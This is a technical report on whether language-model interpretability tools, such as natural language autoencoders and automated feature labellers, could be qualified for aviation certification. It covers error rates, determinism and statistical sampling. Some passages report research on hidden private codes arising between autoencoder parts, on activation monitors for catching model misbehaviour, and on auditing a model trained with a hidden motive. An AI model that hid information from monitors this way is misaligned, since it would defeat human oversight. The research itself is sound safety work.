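Some newer tools generate a few sentences describing the activations from one moment in a network's processing, rather than labeling features. The most prominent are natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

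A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the subject network, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Training has two stages:

1. Another language model reads passages of text and writes short summaries of what a model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
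2. The verbaliser writes new descriptions of many activations, and the reconstructor tries to recover each activation. The verbaliser receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original, and the reconstructor learns from its errors.

Researchers measure the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

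An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means reconstructing from the text is no better than using the average. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the second brought the Claude autoencoders to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable because of the first stage and a penalty for moving too far from it.

### How false text can give a good reconstruction

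In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's text for a passage about Korean historical records includes the false claim that the passage refers to a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". The claim still conveys that the passage is about Korean history, which may be most of the information needed for the reconstruction. The researchers also found that deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

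Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the details in an autoencoder's texts affect its reconstruction. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from the texts of a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B with a false alternative, and only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. That figure is a lower limit, because the test often misses content that is known to be in the activation. But the reconstruction also still worked when the texts were paraphrased and collapsed when their content words were masked, so it seems to depend on the general topic.

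The reconstructor can learn to associate a false statement with some property of the activation, so that the statement works as a private code. In small artificial networks whose content was known exactly, Dingeto found that the two parts had developed such codes in all five standard training runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in the Claude autoencoders by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. These changes worsened the reconstruction only slightly, so there is little evidence of such codes in the larger models.

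The starting text also affects how plausible an autoencoder's explanations are after training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a comparison between the original autoencoder and one that began with implausible explanations. The second stage of training did not correct the bad start. Afterwards, a language model judged 0.7% of that autoencoder's claims plausible, against 7.6% for the original.

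### How much of the text is unsupported

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' language models. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. A claim counted as an error if the source contradicted or did not support it. In a second test, a language model saw only the explanation and had to pick the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates.

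| Subject network | Claims unsupported or contradicted | True continuation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can identify its source very well even when most of its claims are unsupported. In one example, the source gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the sentence is about somebody's real name, but gives three different names, all wrong.

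These percentages measure the share of claims that the source text doesn't support, not the share that are false about the activation. A network that predicts text also represents what may come next, so a correct description of that prediction could be counted as unsupported because the words are not in the source. Nobody has an equivalent check for claims about the network's internal reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that errors about the source text raise doubts about those claims too.

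The studies differ on whether errors increase with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the Claude autoencoders made false claims at a substantial and roughly constant rate throughout training. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They proposed a different reward that kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

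Rewarding true claims can reduce false ones, but it can also make the text vague. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the autoencoder made fewer false claims mainly by being less specific. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the autoencoder trained without the reward wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with it described an academic event, probably at a university. Using the reward only for a short period at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate with much less loss of detail.

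A labeller could improve its measured accuracy by giving vaguer labels. The label "something on the runway surface" is wrong less often than "painted centreline stripes", but it cannot support a trace to the centreline requirement. An applicant who reports an error rate therefore also needs to show how specific the labels are.

### Useful for investigations, but not a primary defence

Anthropic uses these tools despite their errors. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for recurring themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other methods. Fraser-Taliente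 and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words. Autoencoders write hundreds of tokens for every activation, so Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the view of Anthropic's interpretability team as of December. The team sees a growing need for monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which may make it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading their output. But the team does not yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary defence.

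An error in a monitor usually does less damage than an error in certification evidence. If a monitor raises a false alarm, somebody investigates and finds nothing, and if it misses a problem, another safeguard may catch it. When an applicant accepts a label without checking it, the label replaces the investigation. The team was judging tools for language models in service, not for certification, but it would be hard to argue that a tool unfit to be the main defence for those models could be the only check on a Level A trace.

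The method would also need substantial changes to work on the runway network. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the subject network and relies on that network's ability to produce language. A copy of the runway network could not write explanations, because it only turns camera images into an angle and a distance. A manufacturer could train a separate language model to read the runway network's activations, but the published error rates would not apply to that combination.

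### How far the figures apply to vision networks

Most of this evidence comes from language models, while many of the networks that manufacturers want to put in aircraft are vision networks. Researchers have also tested automated labels for vision networks, but mainly on general collections of photographs.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) checks a label by generating pictures of the concept it names and comparing the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary pictures. When the paper applied this test to several labelling methods, label quality differed considerably between them. The test is good at finding labels that are too broad or wrong. It is less suitable for finding a cause that the label omits. If a neuron labelled "painted centreline stripes" also responds to sealed cracks, the generated pictures will show stripes, and the cracks will affect the result only if some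 of the ordinary pictures happen to contain them.

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA, an agent that can create and edit images to test its ideas about a neuron. They tried it on several vision networks and on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they already knew. MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. This comparison is relevant because a tool is qualified against the process it replaces. However, no authority has accepted human labelling of features as a certification process, and a person who sees only painted stripes can overlook the sealed cracks as easily as MAIA can.

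The same kinds of error are likely to occur with vision models as with language models, because they result from how researchers choose examples, which is much the same for pictures and text.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over, so neither the 6% of features with poor sensitivity in Gemma 2 nor the 36% of activating examples missed in Llama 3.2 is a reasonable estimate for the runway labeller. A runway network deals with far fewer subjects than a language model, which should make its features easier to label. But the explainer would have to recognise small, blurred details in pictures taken from a moving aircraft, and may need to give different labels to causes that look almost the same, such as worn paint and sealed cracks.

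The manufacturer would have to measure the error rate on its own network. Its engineers could use a flight simulator to add a rare cause to thousands of pictures and count how many labels omitted it. They could do this only for causes they had thought to include in the simulator.

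## Whether a tool with a known error rate can be qualified

DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, allowed applicants to qualify only deterministic tools, and language models often answer the same question in different ways. At the ELISA workshop, Charrier gave this as a reason to keep a human in the loop. This argument combines repeatability with correctness, which are separate properties. A labeller is repeatable if it always gives the same feature the same label, and it is correct if that label is right. An applicant can make a language model largely repeatable by fixing its weights, settings and hardware, but a repeatable labeller that mistakes sealed cracks for painted stripes will make the same mistake every time.

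### What the standards mean by "deterministic"

Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, gives DO-178B's definition of deterministic tools as those that "produce the same output for the same input data" when they run in the same environment. Kornecki notes that the definition does not cover how the tool generates its output, so an applicant may not have to prove anything about the tool's internal behaviour.

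The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) called the strict reading of determinism, in which the same input must always give exactly the same output, "often too restrictive". It also accepted a tool as deterministic if the applicant could show that every possible variation of its output was correct. Its example is a drawing tool that stores diagrams in data tables. The user can't control the sequence of the entries, so two files may differ even though both are correct. Tools that affect the executable program installed in the aircraft still had to give identical output.

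An FAA research report, *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, rejected the relaxed reading of determinism because a correctly implemented mathematical function cannot give two outputs for one input. The report also found that companies did not know how to demonstrate determinism. It suggested replacing it with "predictability" because engineers might be able to measure that.

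The relaxed 2003 reading of determinism is no longer in the order, because the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) deleted the chapter on tools. It also deleted eleven other chapters. Newer documents covered the deleted chapters' topics, or the FAA had dropped those topics. DO-330 still covers determinism in the last paragraph of section 2.0. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) cites that paragraph in its list of what an applicant should put in the plans for a TQL-5 tool, which includes the "means to ensure the determinism of the tool". The Forum does not explain how much variation is acceptable, so an applicant who wants to rely on the 2003 reading should get the authority's agreement first.

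Even the relaxed reading would help a labeller only a little. If the explainer calls a feature "painted centreline stripes" in one run and "white stripes along the centreline" in the next, the difference is harmless because both labels lead to the same requirement. If a third run gives "long thin lines on the runway", the label now includes the edge lines and the trace may change. A language model that samples its words gives some probability to almost any text, so the applicant could not show that every possible label is correct. Restricting the tool to a fixed list of sixty concepts would let the applicant list every possible label, but most of them would still be wrong for any particular feature.

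*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes another way to limit variation in regulated software development. Engineers define the properties a result must have before the model runs, then check the result before it becomes part of the official software. This suits generated code, which engineers can test. Using it for labels would require a reliable check on each label, and an applicant with such a check would not need to qualify the labeller.

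### Why labels can change with random sampling turned off

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. With sampling turned off, it always picks the most probable token. The label should then be the same every time, but it sometimes changes.

Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, study the numerical causes. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Take a computer that keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4:

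(1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1,000

(0.4 + 0.4) + 1,000 = 1,001

Rounding removes each 0.4 in the first line, but in the second the two are added first, and their sum is too large to be rounded away. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests it handles at once. The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. If "stripes" is slightly more probable than "lines" in one run and slightly less probable in the next, the rest of the label may change too.

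An applicant who runs the model on its own computers can control most of this variation by fixing the chips, the software versions and the number of requests per batch. Researchers are also building systems that make the output deterministic, such as LLM-42 and CoRun, both from 2026. The applicant can then label all 16,384 features twice and compare the results. Companies interviewed for the FAA's research report similarly suggested repeating tests to show determinism.

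An applicant has less control over a model hosted by a vendor, because other customers' requests can affect how the vendor groups requests for processing. The applicant may also be unable to turn off sampling. According to Google's documentation, cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026), models from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward ignore the three settings that control sampling.

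Repeatability can also hide unreliable labels. If the explainer gives five different labels in five runs, engineers can see that any one of them may be wrong. Turning off sampling removes that warning sign without making the label more accurate. An applicant could produce the official label with sampling off, then run the model several more times with sampling on to see whether the labels vary. But this would not catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

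### Meeting a requirement and having a low error rate

Determinism matters for an ordinary tool because it makes test results reusable. If a coding-standard checker finds a violation during qualification, engineers can expect it to find the same violation in the project. Holloway and Graydon show that DO-330 relies on this kind of reasoning. Under DO-330, evidence that a tool is correct with respect to its operational requirements supports the conclusion that it performs its function, and this argument does not depend on the tool's error rate.

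Evidence about a labeller would have to be statistical. Engineers would check a random sample of its labels and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical framework for certifying AI, similarly contrasts neural networks with deterministic code that engineers can validate against defined requirements.

A sampling argument doesn't require a repeatable tool. If the engineers draw their sample from the labels that will go into the certification file, they can estimate the error rate of those labels even if the tool would produce different ones on another run.

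The applicant could write the error rate into the tool's operational requirements, for example "No more than 1% of labels shall be wrong." Engineers can verify this by checking a large enough sample of labels. Validation is harder because the applicant has to show that a 1% error rate is acceptable for the certification credit claimed.

Aviation certification has some precedent for accepting imperfect tools. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) notes that DO-178C added a step in which the developer assesses known tool problems and deals with any that could harm the airborne software. The 2003 order suggested that the requirements for a verification tool include an analysis of what the tool will not do and how to make up for it, such as with extra test cases.

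Knowing when a tool fails is more useful than knowing how often it fails. If a coding-standard checker misses violations in files of more than 10,000 lines, the engineers can review the long files themselves. But they can't tell which labels to review if they know only that 1% are wrong. The applicant would therefore have to find out when the labeller fails. For example, it might omit causes that account for less than 2% of a feature's activating patches. The engineers could then search for rare causes in every feature that the trace relies on.

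Authorities may become more willing to accept statistical evidence. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes ED-324 as moving from deterministic function to statistical limits on performance. That change concerns the network in the aircraft, where other equipment can catch a bad estimate. An applicant could cite the change in support of a labeller, but would still have to explain how a bad label would be caught.

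### How many labels the engineers must check

The formula for missing a rare cause also applies to wrong labels. If the true error rate is *p*, the engineers have a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finding no errors when they check *n* randomly chosen labels.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, they need a sample large enough to make this chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

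This gives 299 labels for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If the plan allows one or two errors, the engineers need a larger sample.

| Errors allowed in the sample | Labels to check for a rate below 1% | Labels to check for a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

Checking 299 labels at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours, and checking 2,995 takes about 500. The engineers must choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed before they start. If they allow no errors, find one and then extend the sample to 473, the labeller gets a second chance to pass and the confidence falls below 95%.

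For 16,384 features, a 1% error rate means about 164 wrong labels, and a 0.1% error rate means about 16. Sampling is a very inefficient way to show that no labels are wrong. If only one is wrong, the engineers must check 15,565 labels, or 95% of them, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, the engineers choose the labels at random. The labels for the first 299 features on the list, or for the 299 with the best scores, could be much more accurate than the rest. Second, the sample comes from the same population as the labels the applicant will use, with the same network, layer, pictures, prompt and model version. Third, whoever checks the labels recognises every wrong one. If an engineer notices only 80% of wrong labels and never objects to a right one, a sample with no detected errors must contain 373 labels instead of 299 to support an error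 rate below 1%.

### Which error rate matters

The 2003 order explains that a verification tool needs less rigour than a development tool because an error can reach the aircraft only if the development process introduces it and the verification tool misses it. In the runway project, that would happen only if the network learned to use something it should ignore, such as tar, and the label left it out.

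Suppose 50 of the 16,384 features have a hidden cause of this kind, and the labeller omits it from the labels of 16 of them. If every other label is right, the overall error rate is about 0.1%, but the labeller has missed 32% of the hidden causes, which are what the applicant most needs it to find.

A random sample of 299 labels would include, on average, only one of the 50 features. It would have about a 74% chance of including none of the 16 wrong labels, so the labeller would probably pass. To show that the labeller misses fewer than 1% of hidden causes, the engineers would need to test it on 299 features with a hidden cause, and it would have to find the cause in every one.

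No one is likely to have 299 such features from a real runway network. The engineers could make some by training test networks on pictures in which tar or shadows always appear beside the centreline. They would know the right answers, but the artificial features might be easier to label than real ones, which would weaken the second assumption.

### Correcting for an imperfect scorer

Checking thousands of labels by hand is slow, so the applicant may want to use the scorer instead. The scorer will accept some wrong labels and reject some right ones, so its rejection rate can't be taken as the share of labels that are wrong. The applicant can correct for these mistakes if it knows how often the scorer makes each kind.

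Let *w* be the share of labels that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong labels that the scorer rejects, and *a* the share of right labels that it accepts. The share of all labels it rejects, *R*, is made up of wrong labels it catches and right labels it rejects by mistake:

R = wd + (1 − w)(1 − a)

Solving for *w* gives:

w = (R − (1 − a)) / (d + a − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

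Suppose the scorer rejects 80% of wrong labels, accepts 90% of right ones, and rejects 24% of all the runway labels. Then:

w = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20

So 20% of the labels are wrong. For the 16,384 features, the rounded numbers are:

| | Scorer rejects | Scorer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 2,621 | 655 |
| Right labels | 1,311 | 11,796 |

If the applicant discards every rejected label, 655 wrong ones remain. The share of accepted labels that are wrong is:

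w(1 − d) / (1 − R) = (0.20 × 0.20) / 0.76 ≈ 5%

The scorer reduced the error rate from 20% to about 5%, which is useful but far from the 1% in the sample requirement. It also sent 1,311 correct labels to the engineers for review.

The correction is only as accurate as the values of *d* and *a*. To measure *d*, the engineers need labels they already know to be wrong. If they use 100 and the scorer rejects 80, the true value of *d* could plausibly be between 0.71 and 0.87. With *a* still at 0.90, the number of wrong labels left after scoring could then range from about 390 to 1,090.

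The formula fails if *d* and *a* add up to 1, because the scorer then rejects right and wrong labels equally often and provides no information. A negative result means that *R* is lower than the share of right labels the scorer is expected to reject. The value of *a* is then probably wrong, or the sample is too small.

An average value of *d* can also hide a low rejection rate for the most dangerous errors. The scorer may reject nearly every label that is obviously wrong but almost none that omit a rare cause, since such an omission barely changes the score. The 655 wrong labels that remain would then include most of the dangerous ones. The applicant should measure *d* separately for each kind of error and use labels from its own explainer, because a scorer that shares the explainer's weaknesses will reject fewer of its wrong labels.

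The engineers can avoid much of this by checking a random sample of the accepted labels themselves. If 5% are wrong, a sample of 299 should contain about 15 wrong labels, and the engineers should notice most of them even if they sometimes make mistakes.

### What happens when something changes

Pothon describes three cases in DO-330's guidance on previously qualified tools. An applicant can reuse a tool without further work if its version, data, operational requirements and environment are unchanged and the new project needs the same or a lower TQL. If only the environment changes, the user can assess the effect without the tool's developer. If the tool itself changes, an impact analysis must identify what the applicant has to verify again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* stresses that the applicant must show that the earlier qualification still holds.

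| Change | Likely treatment under DO-330 | What the applicant would probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same model runs on new chips | Changed environment | Compare old and new labels, and investigate any differences |
| The vendor retires the model version | Changed tool | Check a new random sample of labels |
| An engineer edits the prompt | Changed tool | Check a new random sample of labels |
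| The manufacturer retrains the runway network | New features and probably a changed tool | Train a new autoencoder, relabel every feature and check a new sample |

When a vendor retires a model version, the labels that version has already produced remain as accurate as they were, and the applicant can keep them as evidence if the runway network stays the same. But if the applicant needs new labels, it has to use the vendor's next model. All of that model's weights may be different, so the applicant can't use the impact analysis to rule out a change in any part of its behaviour.

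The explainer's prompt needs the same version control as the rest of the tool, because even a small edit applies to every feature. For example, adding "be concise" to the instructions could make the explainer drop "or sealed cracks" from a label.

Prompts create another problem because engineers can easily change them and retest. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and test each on a fresh sample of 299 labels. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing with no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 64%. If the engineers report only the version that passed, they will greatly overstate the evidence. They should choose the prompt first, then test it once on features they have not used before.

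Retraining the runway network is the most disruptive change. The sparse autoencoder learned its directions from the old network's activations, so the engineers would normally have to train a new one, and feature 2,071 might then stand for something else. The autoencoder is part of the chain that the applicant qualifies, so replacing it changes the tool as well as its inputs. The earlier error rate may suggest what to expect, but it was measured on a different population of labels. It would be better for an applicant to finish training the network before starting the 2,995 checks.

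### Whether past use can count as evidence

DO-330 allows an applicant to use a tool's service history to support a higher TQL. Pothon describes a possible approach in which the applicant first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and records how it performs. If the record shows that certain other verification activities never find an error, the applicant can propose to drop them and use the record to help qualify the tool at TQL-4.

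Suppose the manufacturer has used the labeller on three runway networks and flown 300 simulated approaches to repaired runways with each. None of the 900 approaches exposed a fault that the labels had missed, so the manufacturer proposes to skip these tests for the fourth network. Even if all 900 were independent and representative, they would show with 95% confidence only that such a fault appears in fewer than about one approach in 300, which is far too weak a bound for a Level A system.

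The record would also combine results from three different networks, and probably from three autoencoders and more than one version of the language model. Pothon describes DO-330's guidance on service history as equivalent to DO-178C's, which covers how relevant the history is, how much of it there is, and how people collected and analysed problems. If a labeller's parts change with every project, it would be hard to show that its history is relevant, however many projects had used it.

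### Whether human reviewers are any better

People make mistakes too, which is a partial defence of the labeller because qualification compares a tool with the process it replaces. The Forum for Aeronautical Software also points out that tools can be better than people at tedious, repetitive tasks, and labelling 16,384 features is such a task.

Nobody is known to have measured how often engineers mislabel features in this kind of work. MAIA's neuron descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, and people averaged 65% in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, but neither result is an error rate for human labels.

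An applicant could run its own comparison of the labeller with engineers. Suppose both are wrong about 5% of the time, and the applicant wants to show with 95% confidence that the labeller's error rate is no more than two percentage points higher. To have an 80% chance of succeeding, it would need about 1,470 labels from each. Scoring the labels would also require knowing the right answers, so many of the features would have to be artificial ones with known causes.

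The engineers and the labeller may make different patterns of mistakes even if their error rates are equal. Ten engineers are likely to make different mistakes from one another, and one who has worked at an airport may recognise sealed cracks and warn the others. A labeller that does not recognise sealed cracks could make the same mistake on every feature that responds to tar. The comparison should therefore count errors for each hidden cause as well as in total.

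## When a label and the check on it share the same flaw

The flaw that makes a label wrong may also let it pass the check, so a high score isn't necessarily independent support for the label. Suppose the explainer wrote "painted centreline stripes" for feature 2,071 because none of its pictures showed a runway repaired with tar. If the scorer's pictures come from the same flights, they won't show one either, and the wrong label will score well.

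### When a check is circular

A check is circular to the extent that it would pass even if the label were false. Comparing how often it passes false and true labels puts a number on this:

c = (share of false labels that pass) / (share of true labels that pass)

If *c* is 0, no false label passes. If *c* is 1, false labels pass as often as true ones, and a pass is no evidence at all. The odds that a label is false (the chance that it is false divided by the chance that it is true) change according to Bayes' rule:

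odds after a pass = odds before × c

The scorer in the earlier example passes 20% of wrong labels and 90% of right ones, so its *c* is 0.22. That lowers the odds that a label is wrong from 0.25 to 0.056, which matches the 5% error rate calculated earlier. But the scorer might pass 85% of the labels that omit a rare cause. For those errors *c* would be 0.94, so the check would barely lower their odds.

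A check can also have a high *c* because it is small. Ten test pictures may contain no sealed cracks by chance, and 300 more from the same source would probably include some. Adding pictures doesn't help when the check is circular, because another 10,000 pictures of unrepaired runways would give the same result. Two independent checks that each have a *c* of 0.22 have a combined *c* of about 0.05, but the combined *c* stays at 0.22 if the second check always repeats the first one's mistakes.

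Circularity could enter the runway project in three ways:

- The engineers build the check from the same data as the label, so neither set of pictures shows tar.
- The scorer has the same blind spots as the explainer. The test pictures do show tar, but both models mistake it for old paint.
- Somebody tunes the labels to the score that later certifies them, and the explainer learns to write whatever the scorer accepts.

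### Test items that give away the answer

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends using separate datasets to write labels and to evaluate them. This prevents a label from passing just because it fits the examples the explainer saw. But if the whole collection has no pictures of tar, splitting it at random produces two sets with the same gap.

The software that builds the test can also make it circular. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could pass such tests without using the label or the text. Chen mainly used fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. These results were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels.

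A typical test there has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and five that do not. In each activating excerpt, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. The other excerpts have no active tokens, so the software marks random tokens in them. The number it marks in each is the average number of active tokens per activating excerpt, rounded up. Because many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, the non-activating excerpts end up with more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

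Chen's rule counts the marks in an excerpt and gives "no" if the count equals the number used for non-activating excerpts, and "yes" otherwise. Across 500 features and 1,001 stored runs, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. Chen had to rebuild the marks because the stored runs did not include them, but the rebuilt marks later matched those produced by the scoring software for every item.

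The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplied it with the number of marks used for non-activating excerpts. A second rule, which doesn't use that number, outputs "yes" if an excerpt has fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in its run. It reached 0.905, but Chen had devised it after seeing the data. Chen therefore froze the rule, registered a plan and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. The result for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, is unresolved because only 27 runs were available and the rule's lead of 0.044 had a 95% interval from −0.134 to 0.171.

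In other tests, the position of a token or the order of the passages hinted at where the activity was. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are centred on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of the activating ones peak at the middle token. Predicting activity only at that token gives a simulation score of 0.732 without any label. In the neuron data that Bills and colleagues released in 2023, the five most active passages always come first. Predicting activity in only those five scored 0.227 without any label. GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the labels, although it did not see the order.

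Chen also gives a limit on how well any rule can do from the marks alone:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

*D* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between how often a set of mark patterns occurs in activating items and in the others. Suppose the runway labeller's software draws either one or two boxes on each picture, and draws one on 80% of the activating pictures but only 10% of the others. Then *D* is 0.7, and a program that counts boxes can score 0.85. If each pattern of boxes is equally common in both groups, *D* is 0 and counting boxes is no better than guessing.

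### Whether the scorers used the giveaways

The counting rule's high score doesn't show that the language models also relied on the marks. Chen tested this by giving each non-activating excerpt the marks of an activating one. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main scorers, changed by only 0.001, so it had not been relying on the marks.

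The evidence is less reassuring for the other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Those excerpts may have been harder, though Llama's acceptance rate fell by less than four points on the same ones. Chen could not run the matched-marks test on Gemini because Google had retired the model by then.

A more direct test is to give the scorer the wrong label. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, on excerpts cut at random positions. Jev's average simulation score over 49 features was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features, so its score depended on the label. This shows that a sound test is possible, but it does not validate the stored fuzzing results, which came from a different scorer and used a different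 kind of score.

Chen proposes a reporting rule that combines these comparisons. A score counts as evidence about a label only if

score with the real label > best score without a label ≥ score with a shuffled label

with all three measured on the same items. In an earlier example, feature 2,071's label had a fuzzing score of 0.80. If counting boxes scores 0.85 on the same pictures, the label's score doesn't count. That would be a verdict on the test and not on the label. Llama failed the first half of the rule on the original excerpts but met it on the matched ones with almost the same score.

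Chen cautions that the results do not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. A preregistered test did not show that the giveaways had reordered features, but it might have missed some reordering, because the artificial giveaway that Chen planted to check the test's sensitivity barely changed the ranking. For an applicant, the score itself matters more than the ranking, because a requirement such as "at least 0.8" sets a minimum score, which an explanation-free rule can reach.

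Chen's rule would not reveal the missing tar either, because on pictures of unrepaired runways the label "painted centreline stripes" would easily beat both a box-counting program and a shuffled label such as "hangar roofs".

### Measures that hardly react to a wrong label

A false label can pass a check because of the measure chosen, even if the test items have no giveaways. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on neurons from vision and language models. They started with a correct label and made it too narrow by removing half of the inputs it covered, or too broad by adding the same number of random inputs. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

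Only five of the 18 metrics fell consistently both when a label became too narrow and when it became too broad: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for 99% of neurons when the label became too narrow, but for only 54% when it became too broad.

As in the earlier detection example, balanced accuracy is most misleading for features that are rarely active. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 runway patches activate a feature, and a label fits those 100 plus another 100 that do not. Half of what the label covers is wrong. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.9995, because it correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive patches. The F1 score combines precision (the share of patches fitting the label that activate the feature) with recall (the share of activating patches that fit the label):

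F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67

Correlation, the basis of the simulation score, passed when the researchers sampled inputs at random. It failed when they drew half the sample from the most active inputs, as Bills and colleagues did when testing their labels. Tests such as CoSy, which generate new pictures from the label, have the opposite weakness: they tend to favour labels that are too narrow.

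Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests removed half of what the label covered, whereas the label for feature 2,071 may omit only 1% of what it should cover. If that label is otherwise perfect, its F1 score is 0.995, so even a measure that passed both tests would barely be affected by the omission of tar.

### Scores that an untrained network can match

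A label can be true of a feature without showing that the network learned anything useful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, labels for the resulting features got fuzzing scores close to those for features from the trained models. In a control where they gave every word a new random representation each time it appeared, the scores were near chance.

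The random networks could not predict text, but their activations still depended on the input words. Their features tended to respond to one word or a few, which made them easy to label. Features of the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, but the scores did not reflect this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider for small models, so the scores might be more informative for a small runway network, although there is no known test of one.

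Similarly, a runway network with random weights could have a feature that responds to white shapes on a dark surface. "Painted stripes" might be a fair label for that feature, even though the network could not steer an aircraft. The score would be a sound check on the label, but it would be circular as a check on the trace from feature to requirement, because it would pass whether or not the network met the requirement.

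In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact. They instead fixed some of the autoencoder's parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest.

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
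| Editing the model through its features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters to an applicant who hopes to confirm labels by changing features and watching the output, because an edit can have the expected effect even when the autoencoder's directions are mostly random. The effect is evidence about what that edit does, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the units the network uses.

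Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. A runway autoencoder could therefore pass the usual tests without a separate feature for tar.

### Scorers that make the explainer's mistakes

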